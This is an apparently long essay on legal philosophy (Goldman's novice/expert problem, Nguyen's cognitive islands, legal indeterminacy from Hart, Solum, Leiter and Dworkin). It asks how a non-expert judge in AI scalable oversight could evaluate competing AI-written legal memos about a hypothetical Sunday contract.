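Tom's lawyer could follow all of these moves, but the judge in scalable oversight may know no law and may face contradictory arguments from two AI systems with extensive knowledge. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks the human version of this question: whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. Goldman counts someone as an expert only if they have a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions in it, whatever their reputation.

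Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might have. The first is the experts' arguments. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice can. Many of the statements in the experts' arguments are esoteric. Even a novice who accepts all the premises may be unable to tell how strongly they support the conclusion, especially if the other expert disputes how strong the support is. So it is hard for the novice to become justified in believing the conclusion by following the argument.

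A novice who can't judge two experts' rebuttals may still be able to compare the experts indirectly. If one has a rebuttal for every point and the other keeps leaving points unanswered, the novice can take this as a sign that the first knows more. Goldman treats this as real but inconclusive evidence, and puts less trust in speed and polish, which a well-coached witness can acquire. In a footnote, he credits the legal scholar Scott Brewer with observing that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Training a model on a judge's verdicts creates the same kind of incentive, because it rewards whatever demeanour persuades the judge. A language model can also produce something that looks like a rebuttal to almost any point, so having an answer to everything is much weaker evidence of knowledge in a model than in a person.

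The novice could also ask what other experts think. Here the number of experts matters less than their independence. Suppose that the contract is in fact either valid or invalid, and that an expert X is four times as likely to call it valid if it is valid as if it isn't. A novice who started at even odds should move to 80% on hearing X call it valid. The effect of a second expert Y who agrees depends on this ratio:

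P(Y agrees with X, given that X is right) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, given that X is wrong)

If Y worked on the question separately and is as reliable as X, the ratio is 4 and the novice should move to about 94%. If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds no evidence however many there are. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this example is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. But the worry about independence is hard to dismiss for AI systems, because ten copies of one model will often make the same mistake, and different models trained on much the same text may too.

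Credentials, the third kind of evidence, have a similar weakness. The people who award them certify that someone has mastered the methods and beliefs they themselves accept, so a credential is partly another form of agreement.

A novice can often find out about interests and biases more easily. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing about interests helps when only one expert has something to gain, but it doesn't help a judge choose between two debating systems that were both trained to win. A bias shared by a whole field is also very hard for an outsider to detect.

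Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers without sharing the expert's knowledge, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a car starts after a mechanic has worked on it. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others or train them.

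Goldman admits that a novice often can't get an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't investigate the expert witnesses. In law, it is also unclear what a track record would show. A prediction that the court will enforce Tom's contract becomes exoteric (checkable by a novice) once the court has ruled, but the claim that the contract is valid may not, because lawyers can still argue that the court was wrong.

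Goldman ends with "neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices' attempts to choose between experts will reliably leave them with better justified judgments.

### Cognitive islands

Outsiders can judge experts by their track records only if they can recognise some results as successes. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen considers fields where they can't. A field is a cognitive island if only experts can evaluate other experts in it. It has no test of expertise that an outsider could use, and no links to another field that has one. Particle physics has no such test, but it isn't an island because it is linked to engineering. Most people can't judge a particle physicist's work, but they can see that nuclear reactors run, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physics. Nguyen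 thinks the most likely islands are morality and aesthetics, because someone with bad moral judgment, for example, won't recognise good moral advice.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi had concluded that moral expertise is of no use to anyone, because novices can't identify moral experts and experts don't need them. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete novice and that even experts need help. Someone who is usually perceptive but has a blind spot about race can pick a friend whose judgment has been good on other moral questions and trust that friend about race. People can even come to recognise that someone is better than they are. Nguyen describes an academic adviser who keeps producing arguments that the student could not have come up with but, after reflection, finds better than their own.

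These replies leave two problems unsolved. People with different starting views will choose different experts, so on an island there is no certificate of expertise that everyone would accept. And people who start with poor judgment will choose advisers who share their mistakes, become more confident, and choose worse advisers next time. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. Training an AI on a judge's verdicts could make the problem worse, because training changes the adviser to suit the judge, whereas a person looking for advice can only choose among existing advisers.

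Law is not on Nguyen's list, and it seems to be only partly an island. Outsiders can check whether a case exists and who won it, but they have a much harder time checking whether sentence 5 reads *Ashdown* correctly. Nguyen suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for a field that is nearly an island, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash. Hard legal questions may fall into the same category.

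A judge can take a system's consistently accurate citations as evidence that it also reads the cases reliably, but only if the two skills go together. GPT-4.1's results in the Polish exam suggest that they don't always, since it did far better on the multiple-choice questions than on the written judgment.

### Checking one objection

A more hopeful reply is that the judge doesn't have to evaluate the whole argument, or the experts, at once. A novice can often check a specific objection. Suppose the system arguing for Tim points out that nobody in *Corrow* raised the day of signing, and supplies the judgment. A person with no legal training can read it and see that Good Friday appears only in the date of the lease. They can also understand why a court that never considered a question is weak authority on it. The objection turns an esoteric dispute about the authority of *Corrow* into an exoteric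 one about what the judgment contains. Argument D is similar, since a novice can check whether parliament amended the bill after the preamble was written.

This is also why the novice may do better with objections than with the memo itself. With a good objection, the judge knows where to look. The student in Nguyen's example only had to recognise the force of the adviser's arguments, not find them. Experiments can measure how far judges use objections this way.

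According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people detect faulty arguments fairly well in typical experiments but less well in ordinary life, particularly when they know little about the subject or already agree with the conclusion. Many bad arguments closely resemble good ones. For example, an attack on someone's honesty is relevant if they are a witness to the signing, but the same attack is usually irrelevant if they are offering a reading of *Ashdown*. *No Trespassing!* calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle a disputed issue themselves, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Checking one objection is much less demanding than settling the whole issue, but it also establishes less.

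A true objection may have an answer that the novice would never think of. In some legal systems, a court must refuse to enforce a contract that is illegal on its face, even if neither party complains. If the court in *Corrow* had that duty and the lease showed its date, its silence about Good Friday suggests that it saw nothing wrong with the day, rather than that it overlooked the question. Someone judging the memo who only confirmed that nobody in the judgment mentioned Good Friday would have marked the memo down for what may be one of its better points.

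## How the law can leave a question open

Suppose the lawyers for Tom and Tim have found every relevant case and answered every objection they can, and a careful reader still finds both conclusions defensible. Someone may have made a mistake that nobody has noticed, or there may be no mistake because the law lets the court decide either way.

Many legal theorists accept the second explanation for at least some cases. They reject Legal Orthodoxy, the term used in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (Etchemendy, 2021) for the view that court judges do not make law, that the law has no gaps, and that legal inquiry can find the answers without outside help. (Dworkin also thinks hard cases have right answers, but for different reasons.) Critics of orthodoxy disagree about how much the law leaves open and why, and which of them is right matters a lot to someone marking a legal memo.

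### Solum's three definitions

Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, compares two sets of results. The first, R, contains every result one could imagine a court ordering, however ridiculous. The second, L, contains the results a court could reconcile with the legal materials as a whole, including constitutions, statutes and earlier cases.

| The law is | If | Version of the contract case |
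|---|---|---|
| Determinate | L contains exactly one result | Tom and Tim sign on a Wednesday, and the contract is for a cart. The court must enforce it. |
| Underdeterminate | L contains more than one result but not all of R | They sign on a Sunday, and the court may read *Ashdown* broadly or narrowly. It may enforce the contract or refuse. |
| Indeterminate | L is the same as R | Parliament repeals every limit on the courts and lets them make any order against anyone. |

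Solum defines the middle row only by saying that L leaves out part of R. Strictly, that would also cover a case with one lawful result, so the table adds "more than one".

The last row needed a change in the law, because nothing Tom and Tim could do would make every imaginable result lawful. Solum argues that even the hardest real case is not indeterminate, because the law still rules out some results. The court will give judgment to one of the parties rather than to a stranger, and it will not declare Mickey Mouse president.

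The size of L also depends on what counts as a different result. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) treats the reasoning in a court's opinion as part of the result. By that definition, two courts that enforce Tom's contract for different reasons have reached different results, and hardly any case is determinate. Tom mainly cares whether L includes a win for each side.

### Justifying a ruling and explaining it

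Asking which rulings the law would justify is different from asking why courts rule as they do. In *Legal Indeterminacy* (1995), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter starts from the class of legal reasons, meaning everything a court may legitimately rely on. This class includes sources such as statutes and precedents, accepted ways of reading them, accepted ways of grouping facts, and operations such as deduction.

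The law on a point is *rationally indeterminate* if the legal reasons do not justify exactly one result. It is *causally indeterminate* if explaining the ruling also requires something else, such as the judge's politics or sense of fairness.

The legal reasons that justify a ruling can differ from the causes that explain it. Suppose the court judge in the Wednesday case has a grudge against Tom and refuses to enforce the contract for the cart. The legal reasons justified only the opposite result, so they do not explain the ruling. Now suppose the law leaves the Sunday case open, but every court judge in the district is devout and always refuses to enforce Sunday contracts. Any local lawyer could predict the ruling, even though the legal reasons do not settle it.

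Leiter deliberately defines rational indeterminacy to cover both underdeterminate and indeterminate law, and thinks Solum makes far too much of the difference. Leiter is concerned with whether courts act legitimately. If the law allows two results, a court judge who picks one is already relying on something besides the law, and it hardly matters that the law ruled out a third. But it matters a great deal to someone marking Tom's memo whether the law rules anything out, because a memo that recommends an unlawful result is wrong.

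### Hart's vehicles in the park

A legal rule can be clear in some cases and open in others. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or an electric toy car. General words like "vehicle" have a core of settled cases and an edge of doubtful ones, a feature Hart called *open texture*.

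Better drafting can shrink the edge, but Hart thought no drafting could remove it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are incomplete too. The people who wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet and had cars in mind. They never decided whether to give up a little quiet for children who enjoy toy cars, so asking what they intended won't settle whether the rule covers toy cars.

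Hart concluded that court judges have discretion at the edge of a rule, where they have to choose between competing interests and so make a small piece of new law. This discretion has limits. *Is there a Naturalistic Alternative* (2014) points out that a legal permission typically covers a limited set of options, so a court may be free to decide A, B or C but not D.

The statute in Tom's case seems to fit this account well. A contract to supply vessels for a mock mass is in the core of "sacrilegious", and a contract signed on a Sunday is at the edge. In Dworkin's story, very few of the legislators had considered whether a Sunday contract was sacrilegious.

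### Realism and prediction

The American legal realists were a loose group of lawyers and academics who wrote mainly in the 1920s and 1930s. According to *Rethinking Legal Realism* (Leiter, 1997), they explained open cases by the methods lawyers use rather than by the vagueness of words. Karl Llewellyn, for instance, distinguished a strict and a loose way of reading precedent. A court can confine *Ashdown* to altar vessels by reading it strictly, or take "the offence lies in the thing promised" as a general rule by reading it loosely. If both methods are legitimate, the same judgment supports two rules, and a judge who applies the methods honestly still has to choose between them.

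According to Leiter Reports' *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis* (2024), calling both methods "legitimate" only means that lawyers and court judges in fact accept them. How often accepted methods conflict is therefore an empirical question, and the realists' evidence came mostly from appeals.

The realists also made a causal claim, that court judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and what seems fair given those facts, and only secondarily to the rules. Leiter quotes James Kent, an early American judge, who admitted that half the time he decided by moral sense and then searched the authorities, where he "almost always found principles suited to my view of the case".

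Leiter (2010), in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, gives an example from the realist Herman Oliphant about promises not to compete. Courts tended to find a way to enforce the promise when the seller of a business made it to the buyer, and a way to invalidate it when an employee made it to an employer. Someone who knew which situation the court faced could predict the ruling better than someone who knew only the rules in the opinions. Jerome Frank, however, thought rulings depended on quirks of personality that no outsider could track.

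In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, had already defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". This is a natural way for a client like Tom to think, since he mostly wants to know whether he will get his money.

Predicting a ruling and finding the correct legal answer call for different evidence. Yablon (1985), in *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, explains that students learn to rank US Supreme Court decisions first. But to predict a federal trial judge's ruling, Yablon would look first at that judge's recent decisions, then at those of the appeals court likely to review the case, then at those of other trial judges the judge probably knows, and "perhaps fourth" at Supreme Court cases. Successful prediction also does not show that the legal materials caused the ruling. Yablon notes that one year's rainfall in the United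 States may be a good guide to the next year's without causing it.

Hart objects to defining law as a prediction of what courts will do. Under that definition, a court judge who asks what the law is would be asking what he or she is about to do. Leiter replies that the realists were describing how courts behave, not defining the word "law". That reply works better for Llewellyn than for Holmes, who said that by law he meant prophecies of what courts will do.

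### The strong thesis

In the late 1970s and 1980s, a left-wing movement in American law schools called critical legal studies went further than the realists. Some of its members held that a skilled lawyer can square any result with the legal materials in any case. The argument, assembled from the writings that Solum and Yablon discuss, goes roughly like this:

1. For every rule there is a counter-rule that supports the opposite result. In contract law, for example, a court won't enforce a promise to pay more for the same work, because the other side gives nothing in return. But it may enforce the promise if it finds that the parties cancelled the old contract and made a new one.
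2. The rules don't settle which of the two applies. That depends on how one describes the facts and how broadly one reads earlier cases, and a skilled lawyer can adjust both to suit the client.
3. The purposes behind the rules don't settle it either, because they conflict. Contract law tries both to protect people from interference by others and to treat them as members of a community.
4. Nothing in the law ranks these purposes.
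5. So the materials can support any result in any case, and the regularities in what courts do must come from somewhere else, such as politics or the backgrounds of court judges.

Lawyers will recognise some of this. Yablon quotes Roberto Unger, a leading member of the movement, who wrote that thoughtful lawyers and law students are troubled by how easily they can argue for incompatible results. Tom's case also looks like a good example, because *Ashdown* can be read in two ways and freedom of contract conflicts with respect for religion.

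But the conclusion is about every case, so one counterexample refutes it. Solum observes that the first paragraph of *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, and that no competent court could hold that it does. In Legal Theory Lexicon, Ben spends an afternoon at a Californian beach, reading and talking with friends about politics, and does not break the federal law against monopolising trade. A critic could change the answer by adding a conspiracy between competitors to the conversation. But if the critic has to add a fact, the law must have settled the case as first described.

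In contested cases, too, the premises don't support the conclusion, because showing that either side could win doesn't show that any result would be lawful. Girardeau Spann, who defends the strong thesis, suggested that the US Constitution's requirement that a president be at least 35 might really be about maturity, so a court could allow a precocious 34-year-old to serve. Solum replies that even on this reading, a very immature eleven-year-old could not be president. Spann's reading loosens the rule and makes the law less determinate, but not indeterminate, because it still rules out some candidates.

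Some defenders rely on a more general doubt about whether words or examples can ever fix what a rule requires. In *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, Pi defends a recent version, arguing that neither precedents nor statutes can limit the set of legally correct outcomes. Solum answers earlier versions with the example of a traffic law that requires motor vehicles to stop at a red light. It is logically possible that "motor vehicle" has never included blue Mercedes cars on Tuesdays, and no further definition could rule out every possibility of this kind. But drivers, police and courts agree on how to apply the rule, and the logical possibility doesn't change how anyone acts. This agreement is enough for someone marking a memo to call some answers wrong, even if it doesn't give the rule a philosophical foundation.

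Ken Kress argued in *Legal Indeterminacy* (1989) that tensions among the values behind the law are not contradictions in the law, which counts against the third premise. Solum cites Dworkin's similar distinction between competing and contradictory principles. Suppose a legislature torn between commerce and religion makes contracts signed before noon on a Sunday invalid and those signed later valid. The compromise satisfies neither value fully, and people could argue forever about whether it is justified, but a contract signed at ten that morning is still clearly invalid.

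This reply is weaker when a court has to use the values to interpret the rule. Solum concedes that if a rule's justification guides its application, disagreement about the justification makes results less determinate. Tom is in roughly this situation, because it is hard to decide what "sacrilegious" covers without asking what the statute is for.

Leiter also fairly objects that if critics can pick hard cases to make the law look open, their opponents can pick absurd ones to make it look settled. The fact that an article's opening paragraph does not violate antitrust law shows very little about how determinate antitrust law is. Easy cases therefore refute the claim that the law is open in every case, but they don't show how much of the law that people actually argue about is settled. Solum concludes that the law underdetermines the results of many, but not all, actual cases, and Leiter points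 out that this concedes rational indeterminacy in those cases. Solum and Leiter seem to disagree more about which question matters than about the law.

### Why litigated cases overstate disagreement

The cases that lawyers read are a poor basis for estimating how often the law leaves a question open. Most events never give anyone a reason to consult a lawyer. When someone does, the lawyer may explain that there is no claim, or the parties may settle. Few disputes go to trial, fewer go to appeal, and only a tiny share of published appeals end up in law school casebooks. A dispute is more likely to get past most of these stages when the law is uncertain, because parties who can both see who will win usually avoid the cost of a trial. Solum suspects that critical legal scholars, who learned and taught law mainly from appeals, generalised from this sample.

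A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the law leaves 50 out of 1,000 disputes open, and half of those reach an appeal court, compared with 2% of the other 950. The court then hears 25 open cases and 19 that the law clearly answers. About 57% of its cases are open, although only 5% of all the disputes were.

The filter is imperfect because people also litigate settled questions when they are overconfident, want to delay payment or disagree about the facts. Leiter adds that George Priest and Benjamin Klein, the economists who developed the modern version of this argument, had in mind uncertainty about the outcome, whatever its source. The parties may settle even though the law is open if everyone knows how a biased judge will rule, and they may go to trial over clear law if nobody knows whether the jury will follow it.

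Selection may also help explain why predicting legal results looks much harder in some studies than in legal practice. Yablon says that lawyers often predict results with considerable success when they advise clients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* describes the best social-scientific models of court decisions as only slightly better than coin tosses. Those models predict cases that reached a court, whereas lawyers also advise on many matters that never do.

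An overseer who tested AI systems only on reported appeals would overestimate how often legal questions are open, and one who tested them only on textbook rules would underestimate it. Surden's *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* starts from the observation that determinacy varies from one legal context to another. A single figure for all of law would therefore not be very useful, and how often experts disagree has to be measured separately for each kind of question.

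### What an evaluator could still mark wrong

If the strong thesis were true, an evaluator could check the memo's quotations but could never call its conclusion legally wrong. Beyond checking quotations, the evaluator could compare memos only by how persuasive they were, and training on a judge's verdicts already rewards persuasiveness too much.

Underdeterminacy leaves much more to check. A memo that told the court to fine Tim would be wrong, because the statute only makes contracts invalid. A memo can also be wrong about how much the law leaves open. If the Sunday case is underdeterminate, the court could lawfully rule for either Tom or Tim, and a memo that claims the law *requires* one of those rulings is mistaken. Sentence 7, "The contract between Tom and Tim is therefore valid", makes that mistake if it means the court has no choice. The opposite mistake is to call the validity of the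 Wednesday contract an open question when the law settles it. An overseer who rewarded every admission of uncertainty would soon get many memos that make this second mistake.

Leiter doubts that a theory is much use to court judges if it tells them only that they could justify either of two rulings but not a third. It is more useful to an overseer, who can catch an error by ruling out the third answer. But it does not help the overseer choose between the other two. A debate judge who had to declare one of them, "valid" or "invalid", the winner would be rewarding something other than legal correctness. On Hart's view, choosing between them is partly making law, so the evaluator would have to ask whether the memo gives good reasons for making the law that way.

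Two good memos on opposite sides are not enough to show that a question is open. As Yablon notes, lawyers can easily construct an argument that fits existing doctrine but that no real court would adopt. A language model can generate such arguments with almost no human effort. The evaluator has to judge whether competent lawyers would accept each memo's reading of the cases, which is harder than judging whether the memo makes sense.

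If legal reasons do not fully explain what courts do, a sound argument may fail to predict the ruling. If an evaluator marked memos against the actual decision, a correct memo on the Wednesday contract would fail because of the judge's grudge, and a badly argued memo against the Sunday contract would pass because the local bench is devout. Tom's lawyer would want both an assessment of the argument and a forecast of the ruling, but an evaluator should mark them separately, because the decision is good evidence about the forecast but much weaker evidence about the argument.

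## The case that hard legal questions have right answers

If Hart is right that court judges make new law when it is unclear whether a rule applies, an evaluator can't call a ruling for either Tom or Tim legally wrong. Dworkin invented the Sunday contract to argue against this conclusion. He defends the right-answer thesis, which holds that nearly every hard case has one legally correct result, even if nobody can prove which it is. He compares such cases to the question of whether Richard III murdered the princes, which can have a right answer even if historians never settle it.

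### No gap between valid and invalid

Dworkin calls "valid contract", "liable" and "crime" *dispositive* concepts, because a judge's duty to rule one way or the other depends on whether they apply. Someone who says Tom's question has no right answer must deny that his contract is either valid or not valid, and can do this in two ways.

One way to argue that a legal question has no right answer, such as whether Tom's contract is valid, is to claim that there is a third category besides "valid" and "not valid". "Is Tom young or old?" has no right answer if Tom is middle-aged, and perhaps his contract is similarly "inchoate", so that the court may enforce it or refuse. The other way is to accept that there is no third category but claim that neither "valid" nor "not valid" is true. Similarly, if someone is on the border of middle age, it may be a mistake to say either that they are middle-aged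 or that they aren't.

Dworkin accepts that a legislature could create a third category of contract, making contracts valid between people over 21, invalid if either party is under 16, and "inchoate" if the younger party is between 16 and 20. But lawyers have no word for such a category, and they treat "not valid" as the plain denial of "valid". An opponent may reply that duties do leave a gap, since a judge choosing a sentence of between three and five years has no duty to pick either three or five. Dworkin thinks this is why lawyers need dispositive concepts, which turn events into a ruling one way or the other, like "in" and "out" in tennis. They couldn't do that if they had a gap of their own.

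Coleman and Leiter, in *Determinacy, Objectivity, and Authority*, object to drawing conclusions about what exists from how lawyers talk. People argue about morality as if there were moral facts, and a sceptic can explain this without accepting that there are any. Their objection does little to defend inchoate contracts as a third category, because whether lawyers recognise such a category is a question about what they mean. But Dworkin needs more than evidence of usage to show that one of the two answers is always true.

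### Vague words and silent lawmakers

The most popular argument that neither answer is true is that "sacrilegious" is vague, so the statute has no definite effect on borderline contracts. Dworkin replies that a statute's effect depends on courts' rules of interpretation as well as the meaning of its words, and such a rule can give a definite result even when a word is vague. For example, if a vague statute changes the law only within the undisputed core of its language, Tom's contract would be valid, because Sunday contracts are outside the core of "sacrilegious".

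Dworkin uses this rule to show that vague words need not make the law vague, though he doesn't recommend adopting it. An opponent can object that the edge of the "undisputed core" is vague too. But on the opponent's own theory, "this contract is sacrilegious" is true, false or neither, and a rule that treats "neither" like "false" covers all three. Dworkin admits that a court judge could still be unsure where a particular contract falls.

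Courts also disagree about which rules of interpretation to use. Dworkin suspects that this kind of disagreement, rather than vagueness, persuades people that there is no right answer.

The familiar forms of legal positivism also imply that a legal question has an answer when lawmakers have done nothing to settle it. Positivism is a family of theories on which law exists only because of something people did, such as issuing a command or accepting a custom. Let *p* be "Tom's contract is valid", and let L(*p*) mean that lawmakers have done whatever it takes to make *p* true. These forms of positivism hold that *p* is true exactly when L(*p*) is. If lawmakers have done nothing either way, L(*p*) is false, so *p* is false and not-*p* is true. This answers the argument that neither *p* nor not-*p* can be true because L(*p*) and L(not-*p*) are both false.

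A positivist can hold that a legal question has no right answer only with a one-way rule, under which a lawmaker's act makes a legal proposition true but the absence of such an act doesn't make it false. Dworkin invents a game to illustrate such a rule.

### Three games about David Copperfield

Dworkin imagines a group of Dickens scholars who agree to discuss David Copperfield as if he had been a real person. He describes three versions of the rules for what they may say.

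| Game | Players may assert a statement about David if | Questions without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Dickens wrote it, or wrote something that he could not consistently have combined with its denial | Very many |
| Second | It passes the first test, or a real person with David's known traits would very probably fit it | Far fewer |
| Third | It fits the established story better than its denial does, because it better explains what David did, said or was | Only ones too boring to ask |

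Suppose someone asks whether David had an affair with Steerforth at Salem House. Dickens never said whether he did, and either answer would be consistent with the book. In the first game, the players can be certain that the question has no answer. In the third, they ask whether an affair would explain David's later thoughts and actions better than no affair would.

The first game is close to looking things up. Players need some logic to work out what Dickens implied, but two careful players with the same book should produce the same list of permitted statements. The third game involves arguing, since players who know the book by heart can still disagree, and sometimes each will have a good case.

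Under rules like those of the first game, Tom's memo would have to stop after sentence 4, because neither the statute nor the two cases state or imply anything about Sundays. Under rules like those of the third, Tom could also assert sentence 5 if it fitted the settled law better than the narrow reading of *Ashdown* and *Corrow*. Dworkin thinks that Tom's question has no right answer in the first kind of legal system and almost certainly has one in the third. The two systems could have the same statutes and cases, so the number of questions without right answers depends on the rules for arguing from the sources as well as on the sources themselves. Which rules a country's lawyers follow is a factual question.

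Even the third game has some unanswerable questions. Nothing suggests that a boy with type-A blood would be more likely than any other to have had David's life, so players should say neither that David had type-A blood nor that he didn't. Such questions are rarer in longer, denser novels and more common about traits that occur at random in the population.

Players can also argue about whether a question is unanswerable, since one of them might find a reason to connect David's character with his blood type. In the first game, anyone can confirm that the book doesn't give the answer. In the third, "there is no right answer" must be argued for, with as much support as "valid" or "invalid" would need. An AI system that calls the Sunday question open has taken a position, and an evaluator should ask for its reasons.

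### The demonstrability thesis

Dworkin thinks that the most influential argument against right answers comes from controversy. It rests on what he calls the *demonstrability thesis*:

> If nobody can demonstrate that a proposition is true, even once people know or stipulate all the relevant hard facts, then it cannot be true.

*Hard facts* are physical facts and facts about people's behaviour, including their thoughts and attitudes. To *demonstrate* a proposition is to support it with arguments that anyone who understands the language must accept or else be irrational. Applied to Tom's case, the argument runs as follows:

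1. Suppose that everyone knows all the hard facts, including what each legislator had in mind.
2. Reasonable lawyers still disagree about how to interpret the statute, so nobody can demonstrate that the contract is valid.
3. For the same reason, nobody can demonstrate that it is not valid.
4. By the demonstrability thesis, neither proposition is true, so the question has no right answer.

The steps are valid, so Dworkin has to reject the thesis. He says it follows from a strict empiricism, on which only hard facts can make a proposition true. If there are other kinds of fact, one could make a proposition true even though nobody could demonstrate it. It may be a moral fact, for example, that slavery is unjust whatever anyone thinks about it. Dworkin doesn't try to prove this here, and relies instead on what he calls facts of narrative consistency. It might be a fact that an affair with Steerforth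 explains David's later conduct better than the alternative, although no experiment or statistic could force everyone to agree.

He then imagines an empiricist philosopher who visits the third game and tells the players that there are no such facts. The players have some evidence against this, since they often agree, and when they don't, they can usually tell a good opposing argument from a bad one. After listening for a while, the philosopher would probably form opinions about David too. It would then be odd for him to give reasons for his own opinion while claiming that nobody can have such reasons.

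This reply shows that the players share standards, but shared training could produce the same agreement. Dworkin considers a version of this worry in which a machine could predict every player's opinions from their blood chemistry, but could not predict astronomers' opinions about how many moons Jupiter has. That might show that the players were not responding to anything in the external world. Dworkin says the philosopher could then reserve the word "true" for astronomy if he liked, but the players would still have better and worse reasons by the standards of their game and no need to play it differently.

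That is enough to keep a literary game going. But if an answer is right only by the standards players learn in training, a group with different training could play just as smoothly and reach different answers. A model and a judge whose standards had adapted to each other would also often agree and rate each other's reasons as good.

The demonstrability thesis can't be true by its own test, because reasonable people who understand it reject it. A defender could restrict it to propositions of law, but would then have to explain why law needs a stricter test than philosophy. Dworkin therefore seems right that a lack of proof doesn't show that a legal question has no right answer, but showing that it has one takes a separate argument.

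### Fit, justification and Hercules

According to Dworkin, a proposition of law is true if the best justification of the settled law makes a better case for it than for its opposite. He judges justifications by their *fit* and their *political morality*. Fit is roughly how much of the settled law someone who believed in the justification would have enacted. Political morality is how close the justification comes to capturing the rights people really have.

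Suppose one theory of the statute is that the state should not help people carry out sacrilegious promises, and another is that the state should protect everything holy, including holy days. Both fit *Ashdown*. The first fits *Corrow* better, unless the court there overlooked the date. With only two cases, the theories might tie, but Dworkin would also test them against the rest of the law, such as any rules about Sunday trading or freedom of contract. He thinks an exact tie on fit is very unlikely in a mature legal system, and that political morality would usually break any that occurred.

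There may be a bigger danger than a tie. One theory might fit the statutes better while the other fits the precedents better, and there may be no common scale for comparing them. Moral sceptics will also say that political morality can't break ties because no theory is morally better than another. Dworkin acknowledges the sceptics' position and the possibility that some moral values can't be compared. He says he has seen no convincing argument along these lines but has "certainly not shown that none could be" given.

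Dworkin also believes that cases without a right answer must be extremely rare in the United States and Britain, if they exist at all. Nobody can test this by reading the law reports, because judges argue in nearly every opinion that one side has the better case, and lawyers would dispute any proposed example of a tie. The estimate comes from his theory, so an overseer has no measured rate of such cases.

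Applying the theory properly would take more time and ability than any real court has, so Dworkin imagines a judge called Hercules. Coleman and Leiter describe Hercules as fully rational and informed, with the entire law before him and the greatest possible capacity for moral and philosophical reflection. In Dworkin's 1975 article *Hard Cases*, the right answer is the one Hercules would reach, and court judges should imitate him to find it. In *Law's Empire* (1986), judges should still imitate him, but mainly because his method serves political ideals such as integrity and justice.

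*Law's Empire* also offers a new argument, which Shapiro (2007), in *The “Hart-Dworkin” Debate*, considers much stronger than Dworkin's earlier ones. One of its examples is *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), in which conservation groups sued to stop a nearly finished $100 million dam that threatened the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The US Supreme Court ruled for the groups. Chief Justice Burger thought courts should apply the plain words of the Endangered Species Act, even if the result was absurd, unless there was strong evidence that Congress did not intend that result. Justice Powell, in dissent, thought courts should accept an absurd result only if there was strong evidence that Congress intended it.

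Burger and Powell agreed on the words of the statute and that Congress had never considered such a case, so looking up more information would not have helped. They disagreed about what makes a statement of law true. Dworkin argues that positivists can't explain this disagreement if they hold that agreement among officials settles what counts as law. Positivists can reply that the two justices were arguing about what the law should be and presenting their proposals as discoveries. Shapiro finds Dworkin's answers to this reply unconvincing, but points out that legal scholars have the same disagreements in law reviews, where they have less reason than a court to disguise a proposal as a discovery.

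### Court judges who tossed coins

Readers who doubt that moral facts exist can't accept Dworkin's way of breaking ties. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the positivist premise that law is ultimately a complex social practice. He tentatively defends the view that American law directs the court to one outcome in all or nearly all cases, leaving aside the choice of remedy. "Directs" is stronger than "determines", because an instruction can determine a correct answer without helping anyone find it, as when someone is told to guess which number from one to twenty a random generator has picked.

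Authorities have punished judges for deciding close questions by tossing a coin, which is part of the evidence that hard legal questions have right answers. New York permanently barred one such judge from judicial office in 1983, and in 2007 Virginia's highest court treated a coin toss as a breach of professional conduct rules. If the law gave no answer and either ruling was lawful, it is hard to say what these judges did wrong as judges.

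The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that when the law doesn't settle a case, a judge shouldn't decide it by tossing a coin, because judges have a professional duty to choose the morally best outcome and a coin toss takes no account of morality. Capps replies that a legal official's professional duty is a legal duty. So if morality favours one outcome, the law requires that outcome. If morality favours neither, Raz hasn't explained why tossing a coin would be wrong.

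Timothy Endicott, who has written a book on vagueness in law, argues that court judges need a strict habit of trying to give effect to the parties' rights, even where the law does not resolve the matter, because they may be tempted to give up too early. Capps answers that a judge who realises that the law does not resolve a case can no longer try to follow it. The reply to Raz also applies here, since a duty to keep trying either leads to an outcome or fails to explain why judges should not decide by flipping a coin.

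This last step is too quick, because a rule can forbid a method without determining the result. A university might forbid examiners from tossing a coin to decide between marks of 64 and 65, even if both are defensible, because it wants them to read the script and give reasons that someone can review. Capps argues that a ban on certain methods would have to cover every arbitrary choice, including any way of breaking a true tie. But a duty to hear both sides and give reasons is narrower, and a court judge can fulfil it even when the two sides are equally strong. Someone who thinks that some legal questions have no right answer could therefore still support punishing judges who decide cases by coin toss.

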